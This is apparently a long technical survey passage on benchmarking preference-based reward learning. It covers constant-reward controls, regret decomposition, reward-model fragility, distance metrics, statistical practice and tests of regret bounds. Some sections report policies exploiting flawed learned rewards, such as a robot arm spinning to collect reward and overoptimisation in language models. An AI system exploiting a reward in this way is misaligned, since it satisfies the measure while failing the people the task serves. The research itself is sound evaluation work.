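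Constant and zero rewards are interchangeable when all runs have the same length. When lengths vary, a positive constant favours longer runs, as in the delivery van example. If a robot's task is to stay upright, favouring longer runs already captures much of the true reward.

In a bandit with a KL penalty, any constant reward makes the reference policy optimal, so the designer can compute the constant-reward control without training anything. DPO has no separate reward model to replace, but the designer can run it on preference labels decided by coin flips.

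### Which datasets need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran these controls on D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, mazes and traffic. D4RL is used for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm trains a policy from a fixed dataset without trying any actions itself. Every D4RL task has a known reward, so hiding that reward seems an easy way to turn the task into a preference benchmark.

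For each of 17 datasets, they trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a common offline algorithm. One policy received the true rewards, one received the dataset's average reward at every step, and one received zeros. They then scored every policy on the true reward and measured the degradation,

$$\frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, R),\; 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, R)} \times 100\%,$$

where $G$, $A$ and $Z$ are the returns after training on the true, average and zero rewards, and $R$ is the return of a random policy. The degradation is zero if any control does at least as well as training on the true reward. Shin and colleagues considered a dataset suitable for testing reward learning if its degradation was over 20%, which leaves a learned reward some room to improve on a useless one.

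| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Flow-Merge-Random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-Medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
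| Hopper-Expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

Only five datasets qualified: two mazes, the traffic task Flow-Merge, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah-Random. The last is borderline, since the returns in the table give 19.98%.

When the random policy is the worst control, the degradation is 100 minus the score of the best control, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The constant reward scores 13 on this scale in Maze2D-Umaze, 97 in HalfCheetah-Medium and 104 in Hopper-Medium.

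Shin and colleagues also report scores on this scale for rewards learned with five ways of choosing the pairs to label. In Hopper-Medium the scores were between 89 and 94. A constant reward scored higher without any labels, so these scores are not evidence that reward learning succeeded. In Maze2D-Umaze the best score was 93.5, compared with 13 for the constant reward, so the labels clearly helped there.

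### Why expert data hides a bad reward

AWR trains a policy to imitate the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to actions that turned out well. The weight of an action is $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the return that followed it, $V$ is the estimated average return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how selective the algorithm is. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero, every weight is 1, and the algorithm simply imitates the data. If an expert produced the data, the result is an expert policy regardless of the labels.

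Other offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because they can't test unfamiliar actions. The reward matters when the data is random or comes from many different tasks. The maze data, for example, consists of trips to random places, so imitating it doesn't teach a policy to stop at the goal.

The results also depend on the algorithm. Maze2D-Medium has a degradation of 86% with AWR but none with BEAR, another offline algorithm, because BEAR did worse than a random policy even with the true reward. A designer should therefore run the controls with the algorithm the benchmark will use.

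The returns themselves are also worth reporting. For BEAR and two other algorithms, Shin and colleagues divide by the absolute value of $G$ instead of the range, so the percentage becomes very large when $G$ is close to zero. BEAR's degradation on HalfCheetah-Random is 160.5%, but the difference is only 1.3 points of return on a task where good policies earn thousands.

### Scores above 100

Some learned rewards scored well above 100, including 176 on HalfCheetah-Expert and 159 on Kitchen-Complete. This is possible because 100 is set by the policy AWR trained with the true reward, not by the optimal policy. Christiano and colleagues' tests also used a trained policy as the reference. On HalfCheetah-Expert, AWR earned 468 with the true reward, while BEAR earned 11,329 from the same data. The learned reward that scored 176 there therefore led to a policy that was slightly better than AWR's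 but still very poor.

A learned reward can also be easier to optimise than the true one. Shin and colleagues suggest this for the kitchen task, where the learned reward may give the algorithm more guidance along the way. Such guidance would help policy training, but it wouldn't mean that the learned reward is more accurate than the true one.

### Later tests

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) confirmed the finding on a much larger scale. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and added two harsher controls, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, some agents performed well with every wrong reward, and a few did better than with the true one.

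Their explanation is that offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data doesn't cover, so they learn to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible. Hopper's recordings end when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within them has to keep the robot upright.

The same study also found limits to this result. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. The true reward also made a clear difference on datasets that mix several policies of different quality. The low degradation that Shin and colleagues found for HalfCheetah-Medium probably has a different cause. AWR scored only slightly higher than pure imitation there (4,096 against 3,898), so there was little improvement to lose by using a wrong reward.

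Li and colleagues suggest scoring this bias in a dataset by dividing the best known return by the gap between it and the return of the worst policy trained on a wrong reward. If the best known return is 100, the score is 10 when that policy's return is 90 and 1 when its return is 0.

The finding has also led to new datasets. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built theirs from the experience of agents that were still learning, stopping when the agents succeeded about half the time. They then checked each dataset with true, zero, random and reversed rewards. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object, the success rate was 98.3% with the true reward, 0.2% with zero reward, 0.4% with random rewards and 0% with reversed rewards.

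A benchmark must pass these controls, but passing them does not guarantee that it can distinguish between reward-learning methods. On the drawer-opening task of Choi and colleagues, the true reward led to a success rate of 100% and the zero reward to 26%, so the reward matters. But an ordinary reward model fitted to 500 labels already reached 98%, which leaves almost no room for a better method to improve on it.

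### Label accuracy and regret with 100 arms

Even on a task where the reward matters, label accuracy can mislead, as the example with three responses showed. With more options, the mismatch can be much larger. Take a bandit with 100 arms whose true rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and two reward models:

| | Pairs in the right order | Arm the policy picks | Plain regret |
|---|---|---|---|
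| Puts the worst arm at the top and is otherwise correct | 98% | Worst | 99, the maximum |
| Puts the best arm at the top and orders the rest at random | About 51% | Best | 0 |

There are 4,950 pairs of arms. The first model misorders only the 99 pairs that include the worst arm, so its accuracy is 98%. The second correctly orders the 99 pairs that include the best arm and about half of the others, so its accuracy is about 51%, barely better than guessing.

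The example assumes that the policy always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward. A KL penalty reduces the regret. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, $\beta = 10$, and the first model gives the worst arm a reward of 101. The penalised policy then picks the worst arm about 10% of the time, and its plain regret is 18, compared with 9.5 for the penalised optimum under the true reward.

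Rewards that fit the preference labels better may also not produce better policies. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five reward-learning methods on 12 D4RL tasks. The methods differed clearly in how much probability they gave to held-out labels, but the policies trained on their rewards had similar returns. This may be partly due to the tasks, which include Hopper and HalfCheetah. To show any such effect, Zhou and Biyik plot the returns from the true and zero rewards next to those from the learned rewards for every task.

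### Splitting the regret in two

When a policy has high regret, the reward model may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to optimise it. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of judging a reward model by the policy trained on it, because it doesn't distinguish between these two causes. A designer can separate the two in an environment small enough to solve.

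Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy and $\pi_{\hat r}$ the policy that is exactly optimal for $\hat r$. With $J$ still computed from the true reward,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\hat r})}_{\text{reward model}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\hat r}) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

The designer already has a program that finds the optimal policy for the true reward and only needs to run it again on the learned reward. The first term can't be negative, because no policy beats $\pi^*$ on the true reward. The second is negative if the trained policy does better on the true reward than the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

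In the two-state process used earlier, moving from A to B immediately has a value of 18, always staying in A has a value of 10, and moving with probability 0.5 at each step has a value of 17.27. Suppose two learners both end up with this last policy, which has a regret of 0.73. The first has a perfect reward model but stopped training too early. Its reward-model loss is 0, and the whole 0.73 comes from optimisation.

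The second learner estimates that staying gives a reward of 2, when the true reward is 1. Under this estimate, staying forever is worth 20 and going is worth 18, so the exact optimum for its learned reward is to stay. Its reward-model loss is 8, and its optimisation term is −7.27. Its regret is low only because training barely changed its starting policy, which went half the time. With more training, the first learner would improve and the second would get much worse.

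| Reward-model loss | Optimisation term | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The method works on this instance |
| Large | Small | The labels, the model class or the fit is to blame, and longer policy training won't help |
| Small | Large and positive | The policy-training algorithm is to blame |
| Large | Large and negative | Weak optimisation is hiding a bad reward model |

The last pattern is the one behind overoptimisation in language models, where more training against a reward model eventually makes the responses worse.

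The split needs a rule for ties, because several policies may be optimal for the learned reward and have different true returns. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy is optimal. The designer can report the best and worst of these returns, or break ties at random and take the average. Regularised regret has no ties, because the penalised optimum is unique. The first term is then $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the learned reward's penalised optimum to the true reward's.

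DPO doesn't fit this scheme. A DPO policy is always optimal for the penalised objective under the reward it implies, so the optimisation term for regularised regret is always zero. Any failure to minimise the DPO loss is therefore counted in the first term.

In larger environments, the designer cannot compute $\pi_{\hat r}$, but can run a simpler check by using the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward. If this policy scores higher than the one trained on the learned reward, the optimiser missed a policy that is better under the learned reward. If it scores lower, the learned reward does assign a higher score to the worse behaviour.

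### Rewards that cannot train a fresh policy

In many methods, including Christiano and colleagues', the policy and the reward model learn together, and the policy produces the behaviours to compare. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that the final policy may be good even if the final reward is not. To test the learned reward itself, they froze it, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored that policy on the true reward.

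In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward. Longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. They think this is because a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model gets little information about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

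Another experiment used a gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The new policies were nearly optimal under the learned reward, so poor optimisation can't explain the results. When the reward model was a single neural network, some of the new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The network had given high rewards to parts of the outer room that the data hardly covered. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and all the new policies then did at least as well as the original ones. The original policies performed about equally well in both cases, so the usual score would not have revealed the problem.

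These failures aren't inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same test on corrected reward functions for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. Fresh policies were near-optimal in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during reward learning. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps, which is sensible for someone who needs a working policy. But this leaves the error in the reward, so a benchmark should also include a longer run.

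### Rewards that rely on the wrong features

A reward model can predict labels well from features that have no effect on the true reward but are correlated with it in the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches a person's itch. They fitted reward models to 52,326 labelled pairs for each task, trained policies on the learned rewards, and compared them with policies trained on the true reward.

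| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor optimisation does not explain the regret, because in all three tasks the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward. For reaching, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

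The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the robot could collect a large learned reward by spinning very fast. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

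Designers can test for such errors by changing the reward model's inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward in the reaching task, performance improved drastically. Removing irrelevant features did little in the feeding task, because the misused feature there does affect the true reward.

Leaving a relevant feature out of the reward model's input also caused failures. In the robot feeding task, it reduced the policy's success rate from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

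After training, the designer of a synthetic benchmark can also generate new pairs that include the final policy's behaviour, label them with the true reward function, and measure the reward model's accuracy again. A large drop in accuracy means that the policy has moved to behaviours where the reward model is wrong. A separate experiment is needed to determine how much of this comes from missing coverage.

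### Distances between reward functions

Although the designer knows the true reward function, a plain difference between it and the learned one can't replace policy training, because reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best unpenalised policy. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

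EPIC, a distance that Gleave and others proposed in 2020, removes such differences before comparing two rewards. It converts both rewards to a standard form that contains no shaping, computes their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of behaviours, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The distance still doesn't measure regret. In the bandit with 100 arms, suppose the first model again gives the worst arm a reward of 101, and the second shuffles the true rewards of all arms except the best. With every arm counted equally, the first model has a distance of 0.17 from the true reward and the second about 0.70. Ranking the models by distance is as misleading as ranking them by accuracy, because the correlation also depends mostly on arms that the policy will never pick.

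Changing the set of behaviours used to compare learned rewards can even reverse the result. Tien and colleagues compared rewards learned from noisy labels with rewards learned from error-free ones. The rewards from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the behaviours in the training data but further from it on the behaviours that policies visited during reinforcement learning, and the policies trained on them performed worse.

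A large distance between the learned and true rewards may also be harmless. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a gridworld where the two rewards differed greatly, yet policies trained on them had almost identical returns. This was partly luck, because in a modified environment the same learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal. A distance can reveal such hidden differences, so it is worth reporting alongside regret.

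Wang and colleagues propose comparing rankings of policies instead. Their method builds a series of policies, each better than the one before, and checks whether a reward model ranks them in the same order. It is meant for cases where the true reward is unknown, and it assumes that an expert produced all the preferred behaviours. In a synthetic benchmark, the designer can drop this assumption and use any policies whose true values are known. The choice of policies matters here too, because a ranking test would find the error in the first 100-arm model only if one of the policies often picked the worst arm.

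### Instances, seeds and intervals

To support a claim about a method, a designer needs many instances, several sets of labels for each instance, and several training runs for each set. Runs that share an instance or a learned reward are not independent. Suppose a designer trains five policies on each of ten learned rewards, and regret has a standard deviation of 1 between rewards and 1 between policies trained on the same reward. The standard error of the average regret is then 0.35, but treating the 50 results as independent would understate it as 0.20.

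The designer can get a valid confidence interval for the average by resampling whole instances with replacement, together with all their runs, and recomputing the average each time. Resampling the label sets of a single instance in the same way shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

Comparisons between methods are much more precise if all methods run on the same instances. Suppose regret has a standard deviation of 1 across instances and the regrets of two methods have a correlation of 0.8. With 20 shared instances, the standard error of the difference between the methods' mean regrets is 0.14. With 20 separate instances for each method, it is 0.32, and reducing it to 0.14 would take 100 instances per method.

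The methods should also share labels where possible. If they choose their own pairs, the designer can assign a fixed random number to every possible pair and use it to draw the label. Two methods that query the same pair then get the same label.

With few runs, the choice of average can reverse a conclusion. Shin and colleagues used three seeds and reported both the ordinary mean and the interquartile mean. On Kitchen-Complete, choosing pairs by expected information gain had a higher ordinary mean score than choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree (159 against 105), but a lower interquartile mean (103 against 139). Zhou and Biyik used 12 seeds for reward learning and gave 95% bootstrap intervals, which is a better practice to follow.

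### Label budgets and tuning

For a fair comparison, every method should receive the same number of answers from the teacher. The number of training pairs is a poor measure of how many answers a method used, because some methods derive several pairs from one answer. Choi and colleagues, for instance, place each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with a few others, then train on all the pairs that the list implies. They correctly count the answers. The count should also include any labels used to start the method or choose its settings. Zhou and Biyik give every method 60 queries, but in their main experiments the methods also start with 8 labelled pairs.

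Training settings can affect results as much as the method does. When Choi and colleagues trained their reward models for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, an ordinary reward model's success rate in a box-closing task rose from 10% to 32%. One version of their own method rose from 23% to 83% and another from 52% to 77%, which reversed their ranking. A new method with carefully chosen settings will often beat an old one with default settings, even if the method itself is no better.

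The true reward must also stay hidden during tuning. If a researcher tries ten equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest true return, its score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Choosing when to stop training by true return has the same effect. Choi and colleagues avoid this by averaging the last five policies of each run.

One alternative is to tune on held-out labels, as Tien and colleagues did. This is fair because a learner with human data could do the same, but higher label accuracy does not always lead to a better policy. In their experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

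The designer of a synthetic benchmark can always draw more instances, so researchers can tune each method on a separate development set, where they can look at the true reward as often as they like. They then fix the settings and run the method once on new instances. Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the report should state that number.

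## Testing a regret bound when its assumptions hold

A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a learner's regret, as a function of the number of comparisons, if certain assumptions hold. A synthetic benchmark can satisfy those assumptions exactly. If the measured regret then exceeds the bound more often than the theorem allows, either the proof or the code contains an error. Regret below the bound is harder to interpret, because the bound may be much too high or the instance may be unusually easy.

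### The usual assumptions

Most theorems on preference learning rely on several of the assumptions in this table. The link function converts a reward difference into a label probability.

| Assumption | How to satisfy it | Numerical check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels follow a known link function, usually the logistic one | Sample every label from that formula | Label one pair 10,000 times; the share of wins should be within about 0.01 of the formula |
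| Realizability | Draw the true reward or the optimal policy from the learner's model class | Fit the learner to exact label probabilities instead of sampled labels; its regret should be practically zero |
| Bounded rewards | Rescale the features and weights | Find the largest value over all responses or runs |
| Coverage | Give enough different pairs a positive probability | Compute the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature differences |
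| Identifiability up to a constant per prompt | Fix the constant, for instance by making each prompt's rewards sum to zero | Add 100 to all rewards for one prompt; label probabilities and regret should not change |
| Known dynamics | Give the learner the transition table | Compare computed state frequencies with those in simulated runs |
| Exact optimisation | Use a closed form, a convex loss or a short list of policies | Compare the learner's objective value with the true optimum |

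Realizability depends on the learner as well as the reward. A linear reward is enough for a learner that fits a linear reward model, but DPO's model class has to contain the optimal policy, which also depends on the reference policy. In the contextual experiment of Han and colleagues, the reference policy is proportional to $e^{\theta_0^\top \phi}$ and the reward is $\eta^\top \phi$. The closed-form solution then gives an optimal policy proportional to $e^{(\theta_0 + \eta/\beta)^\top \phi}$, which belongs to the same class. If the reference policy were an arbitrary table of probabilities, the optimal policy would usually fall outside the class, even with a linear reward.

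Chen and Tan prove in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that every algorithm needs coverage when rewards are linear. Coverage means that the feature difference between any two actions for a prompt is a linear combination of the feature differences between actions compared in the dataset. Without it, two reward functions can produce the same label probabilities but have different best actions, and no algorithm's regret goes to zero on both. Suppose responses A, B and C have one-hot features. Comparing A with B and B with C provides coverage, because those two differences add up to the difference between A and C. The dataset lacks coverage if it compares only A with B, because those labels don't depend on C's reward.

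The eigenvalue check must account for the unknown constant for each prompt, which also produces a zero eigenvalue. With one-hot features, there should be exactly one zero per prompt. Any further zero means the pairs don't connect all the responses. Han and colleagues therefore state their coverage condition only for the directions that can be learned from labels.

The theorem also requires the candidate responses to differ in every direction that matters, which is always true with one-hot features. Finally, the DPO loss must have a unique minimum with unlimited data. With linear or tabular policies the loss is convex, so coverage guarantees this.

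### Measuring a growth rate

A bound usually predicts how fast regret changes with the number of labels $n$ or rounds $T$. Each common prediction is a straight line when plotted on suitable axes.

| Predicted regret | Axes | Line | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regret $C/\sqrt{n}$ | Both logarithmic | Slope −1/2 | Divides regret by 3.2 |
| Simple regret $C/n$ | Both logarithmic | Slope −1 | Divides regret by 10 |
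| Simple regret $e^{-cn}$ | Logarithmic for regret only | Falling | Raises regret to the tenth power |
| Cumulative regret $C\sqrt{T}$ | Both logarithmic | Slope 1/2 | Multiplies regret by 3.2 |
| Cumulative regret $C\log T$ | Logarithmic for rounds only | Rising | Adds a constant |

The sample sizes should span several orders of magnitude. If each average regret has a standard error of 10%, two sample sizes that differ by a factor of 100 determine the slope with a standard error of 0.03. With a factor of 2, the standard error is 0.20, which is too large to separate a slope of 1/2 from one of 3/4. Some forms also grow at nearly the same rate over a limited range. Between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, $(\log T)^2$ and $T^{1/4}$ both grow by a factor of 1.78. They differ clearly only between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, where the first grows by a factor of 1.56 and the second again by 1.78.

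A high $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains, is weak evidence that the curve has the right form, although experimenters often use it to compare forms. If cumulative regret follows $\sqrt{T}$ perfectly, a fitted curve of the form $a + b\log T$ still reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.89, because both curves rise steadily. A better test is to fit each form to the early rounds and compare how well they predict the later rounds. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole runs, since the cumulative regrets of neighbouring rounds share almost all their terms.

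A single straight line may also be the wrong model. *LatentCP-DPO* describes a variant of DPO that estimates how uncertain the reward differences are, then trains for the worst case within that uncertainty. Its synthetic test kept the labelled data fixed and increased the number of unlabelled training examples. The average regularised regret first fell roughly in proportion to one over that number, then levelled off above zero. A line fitted to both parts would have too shallow a slope to describe the initial fall.

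The plateau is consistent with the paper's lower bound, which shows that the caution built into the training objective can cause a bias that more unlabelled examples don't remove. The proof covers pairwise labels, while the experiment used rankings of four responses, so the bound makes the plateau plausible but doesn't predict its height. Poor optimisation is an unlikely cause, because in 15 separate runs the training objective ended within $10^{-8}$ of its global optimum.

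### A rate that changes with the penalty

Some theorems predict that regret's growth rate depends on a setting, which allows a sharper test than a single curve. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that can form cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. No reward function can produce such cycles, so the designer fixes a hidden matrix $\Theta$ instead. The labeller prefers an item with features $\phi_1$ to one with features $\phi_2$ with probability $\sigma(\phi_1^\top \Theta \phi_2)$. The matrix is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses every sign), so swapping the two items changes a probability of $p$ into $1-p$.

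The best policy is then an equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can beat it with probability above one half after the penalties are applied. A policy's regret in one round is one half minus its penalised win probability against its strongest opponent. The penalty has weight $1/\eta$, which plays the role of $\beta$.

The theorem limits cumulative regret to the smaller of two quantities, one growing as $\eta(\log T)^2$ and the other as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The first, faster rate is possible because the penalty makes the objective curved, so the regret in each round is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated matrix. The squared error after $t$ rounds is on the order of $1/t$, and these terms add up to about $\log T$. Without a penalty, the regret in each round is proportional to the error itself, which is on the order of $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the sum is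 about $2\sqrt{T}$. Earlier proofs of the fast rate used the closed-form solution for the KL penalty, but Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty is enough.

The experiments tested the theorem with 20 items in 5 dimensions and 40 items in 10 dimensions. The matrix $\Theta$ was built from random perpendicular directions and a two-by-two block with entries $s$ and $-s$, so $\Theta$ was skew-symmetric with rank 2. In each round, one player followed the equilibrium for the current estimate of $\Theta$, and the other chose items uniformly to provide coverage. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, with 20 seeds per setting, and $\eta$ ranged from 0.01 to 10,000.

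Cumulative regret followed $\log T$ with $\eta = 0.01$, a strong penalty, and $\sqrt{T}$ with $\eta = 1{,}000$. Total regret after 10,000 rounds first grew in proportion to $\eta$ and then levelled off, as expected if the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. This pattern is more convincing than either curve alone, because a different explanation would have to account for both rates and the levelling off. The bound contains $(\log T)^2$, but regret at $\eta = 0.01$ follows $\log T$, so the bound may be too high by a factor of $\log T$. Lee and colleagues compare the two forms by $R^2$, which can't settle whether it is.

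The theorem also predicts the value of $\eta$ at which the rate changes. This value is proportional to $\sqrt{T}/(d^2\log(T/d))$, so going from 5 to 10 dimensions should lower it by a factor of 3.6, all else equal. But the 10-dimensional test also used a matrix with twice the norm, which lowers the predicted value too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

Two details of this experiment are worth checking in similar ones. First, the theorem assumes that the nuclear norm of $\Theta$ (the sum of its singular values) is at most $S$, but the code sets the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) to $S$. For a matrix of this kind, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2}$ times the Frobenius norm, so in the smaller test the assumption holds with a limit of 7.1, not 5. Second, computing the equilibrium becomes unstable when the penalty is weak, so Lee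 and colleagues solved a series of problems with gradually weaker penalties. A program can verify the result, because the equilibrium for any estimated matrix must score exactly one half against its strongest opponent under that matrix.

### Loose bounds

A proof typically replaces several quantities with their worst possible values, and the resulting overestimates multiply. For example, many bounds contain the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope over the range of possible reward differences. This factor is 22 if the differences can reach 3 and 405 if they can reach 6. For two behaviours with similar rewards, the inverse slope is only about 4. A bound with such a factor can be correct and still exceed the regret of a learner that always uses the worst policy.

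*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses this problem by checking an intermediate step of the proof as well as the final rate. The method starts from a proxy, which is a flawed reward function written by a person, and learns corrections to it from preference labels. The theorem states that cumulative regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are known, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the return is linear in known, bounded features.

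The test used three random decision processes with six states, three actions and runs of four steps. There are $3^6 = 729$ deterministic policies that ignore the time step, so the program could find the best one by computing the exact value of each. The true reward gave every state–action pair its own weight. To make a flawed proxy, the experimenters copied this reward, chose a policy from the worst quarter by true return, and added a bonus to the three state–action pairs that policy visited most. The bonus was large enough that the best policy for the proxy also fell in the worst quarter, at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The reference policy was at the 40th percentile.

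In each round, the algorithm normally compares a run of the best policy for the repaired reward with a run of the reference policy. It instead compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain if the data have ruled out either of the usual policies, or if the usual comparison would be much less informative, with the threshold set by a tolerance $C_1$.

The bound depends on this fallback. Cumulative regret averages over the two compared policies, so a mediocre reference policy adds a fixed amount of regret in every round it is used. Regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if the algorithm eventually stops using that policy. But with a wide confidence set, the algorithm can't rule out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The experimenters therefore multiplied the theorem's width by $10^{-3}$. They used separate seeds to choose the smallest factor that kept the optimal policy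 in the set in at least 99% of iterations, without looking at regret.

They ran 50,000 rounds with 20 seeds for each process and for three values of $C_1$. On logarithmic axes, they plotted the measured regret, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, the regret of always using the worst policy, and the sum of the proof's per-round limits. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ over the second half of the rounds in every setting. The per-round limit held throughout every run, and the optimal policy never left the confidence set.

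The limit for each round is the more informative result, since an error in the proof's central inequality would probably have shown up somewhere in millions of rounds. The growth rate is weaker evidence because the second half of a run only doubles $T$, which increases $\sqrt{T}$ by 41%, and many slower rates would also pass. The paper acknowledges that the test does not verify the theorem's constants either, because it uses a smaller confidence set.

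The bound does not cover the paper's main experiments, on tasks such as traffic control and insulin treatment. These experiments set $C_1$ to zero, which makes the algorithm use the reference policy in every round. The algorithm's regret, as the theorem defines it, then grows in proportion to $T$ unless the reference policy is optimal, no matter how good the other policy becomes.

### Fixed instances and the worst case

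A worst-case bound has to hold for the hardest instance at each amount of data, so regret on a single fixed instance can fall much faster than the bound. Chen and Tan prove how much faster for an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. The algorithm computes the share of wins for each compared pair and clips any share outside the range that the limits on the reward allow. It then applies the inverse logistic function to each share to estimate the difference in reward. To compare two actions, it combines these estimates using the weights that minimize variance. It picks the action that beats all others for the prompt.

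For large $n$, the expected simple regret is at most $e^{-n/(CH)}$, where $C$ is a constant and $H$ measures the hardness of the instance:

$$H = \max \frac{\gamma}{\Delta^2}.$$

The maximum is over all prompts and suboptimal actions, $\Delta$ is the reward gap between an action and the best one, and $\gamma$ reflects the variance of the estimated gap. If all labels compare A directly with C, then $\gamma = 1$. If half the labels compare A with B and the other half compare B with C, then $\gamma = 4$, and learning whether A beats C takes four times as many labels.

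Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form. For each instance in a broad class, they construct a second instance at most eight times as hard, and no algorithm can do better than this exponential rate on both. They extend the upper bound to decision processes with known transitions, where the gaps are between whole policies. A version that adds noise to protect the labellers' privacy keeps the same order of exponent once the dataset is large enough.

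The same algorithm has a worst-case bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two results are compatible, as the table shows for the earlier example of a learner that picks whichever of two actions won more comparisons.

| Comparisons | Expected regret with a gap of 0.15 | Largest expected regret over all gaps | Gap that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
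| 10,000 | Below $10^{-14}$ | 0.0034 | 0.015 |

The second column falls exponentially, while the third falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the hardest gap shrinks as the sample size grows. If an experimenter fixes the gap and adds data, regret will therefore drop far below the worst-case bound, but this neither confirms nor refutes the bound. To test the rate, the experimenter has to find the hardest gap again at each sample size.

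Chen and Tan's conference paper contains no simulations. A benchmark could test the exponential rate by plotting the logarithm of regret against $n/H$ for instances of different hardness. The slopes should be similar across instances. But tiny regrets are hard to measure. With a gap of 0.5 and 400 comparisons, the learner in the example picks the wrong action less than once in a million attempts, so a thousand runs would almost certainly show zero regret. For two actions, a program can compute the error probability from the binomial distribution instead. For larger problems, the test has to use small datasets, where the theorem may not yet apply.

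Random instances may also miss the cases where an algorithm fails. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* constructs such cases for earlier algorithms that had regret bounds. In the bandit with rewards 1, 0 and 0, the algorithm VPO favours actions whose advantage over a fixed comparison policy is uncertain. It can end up comparing the two zero-reward actions with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the action whose reward is 1.

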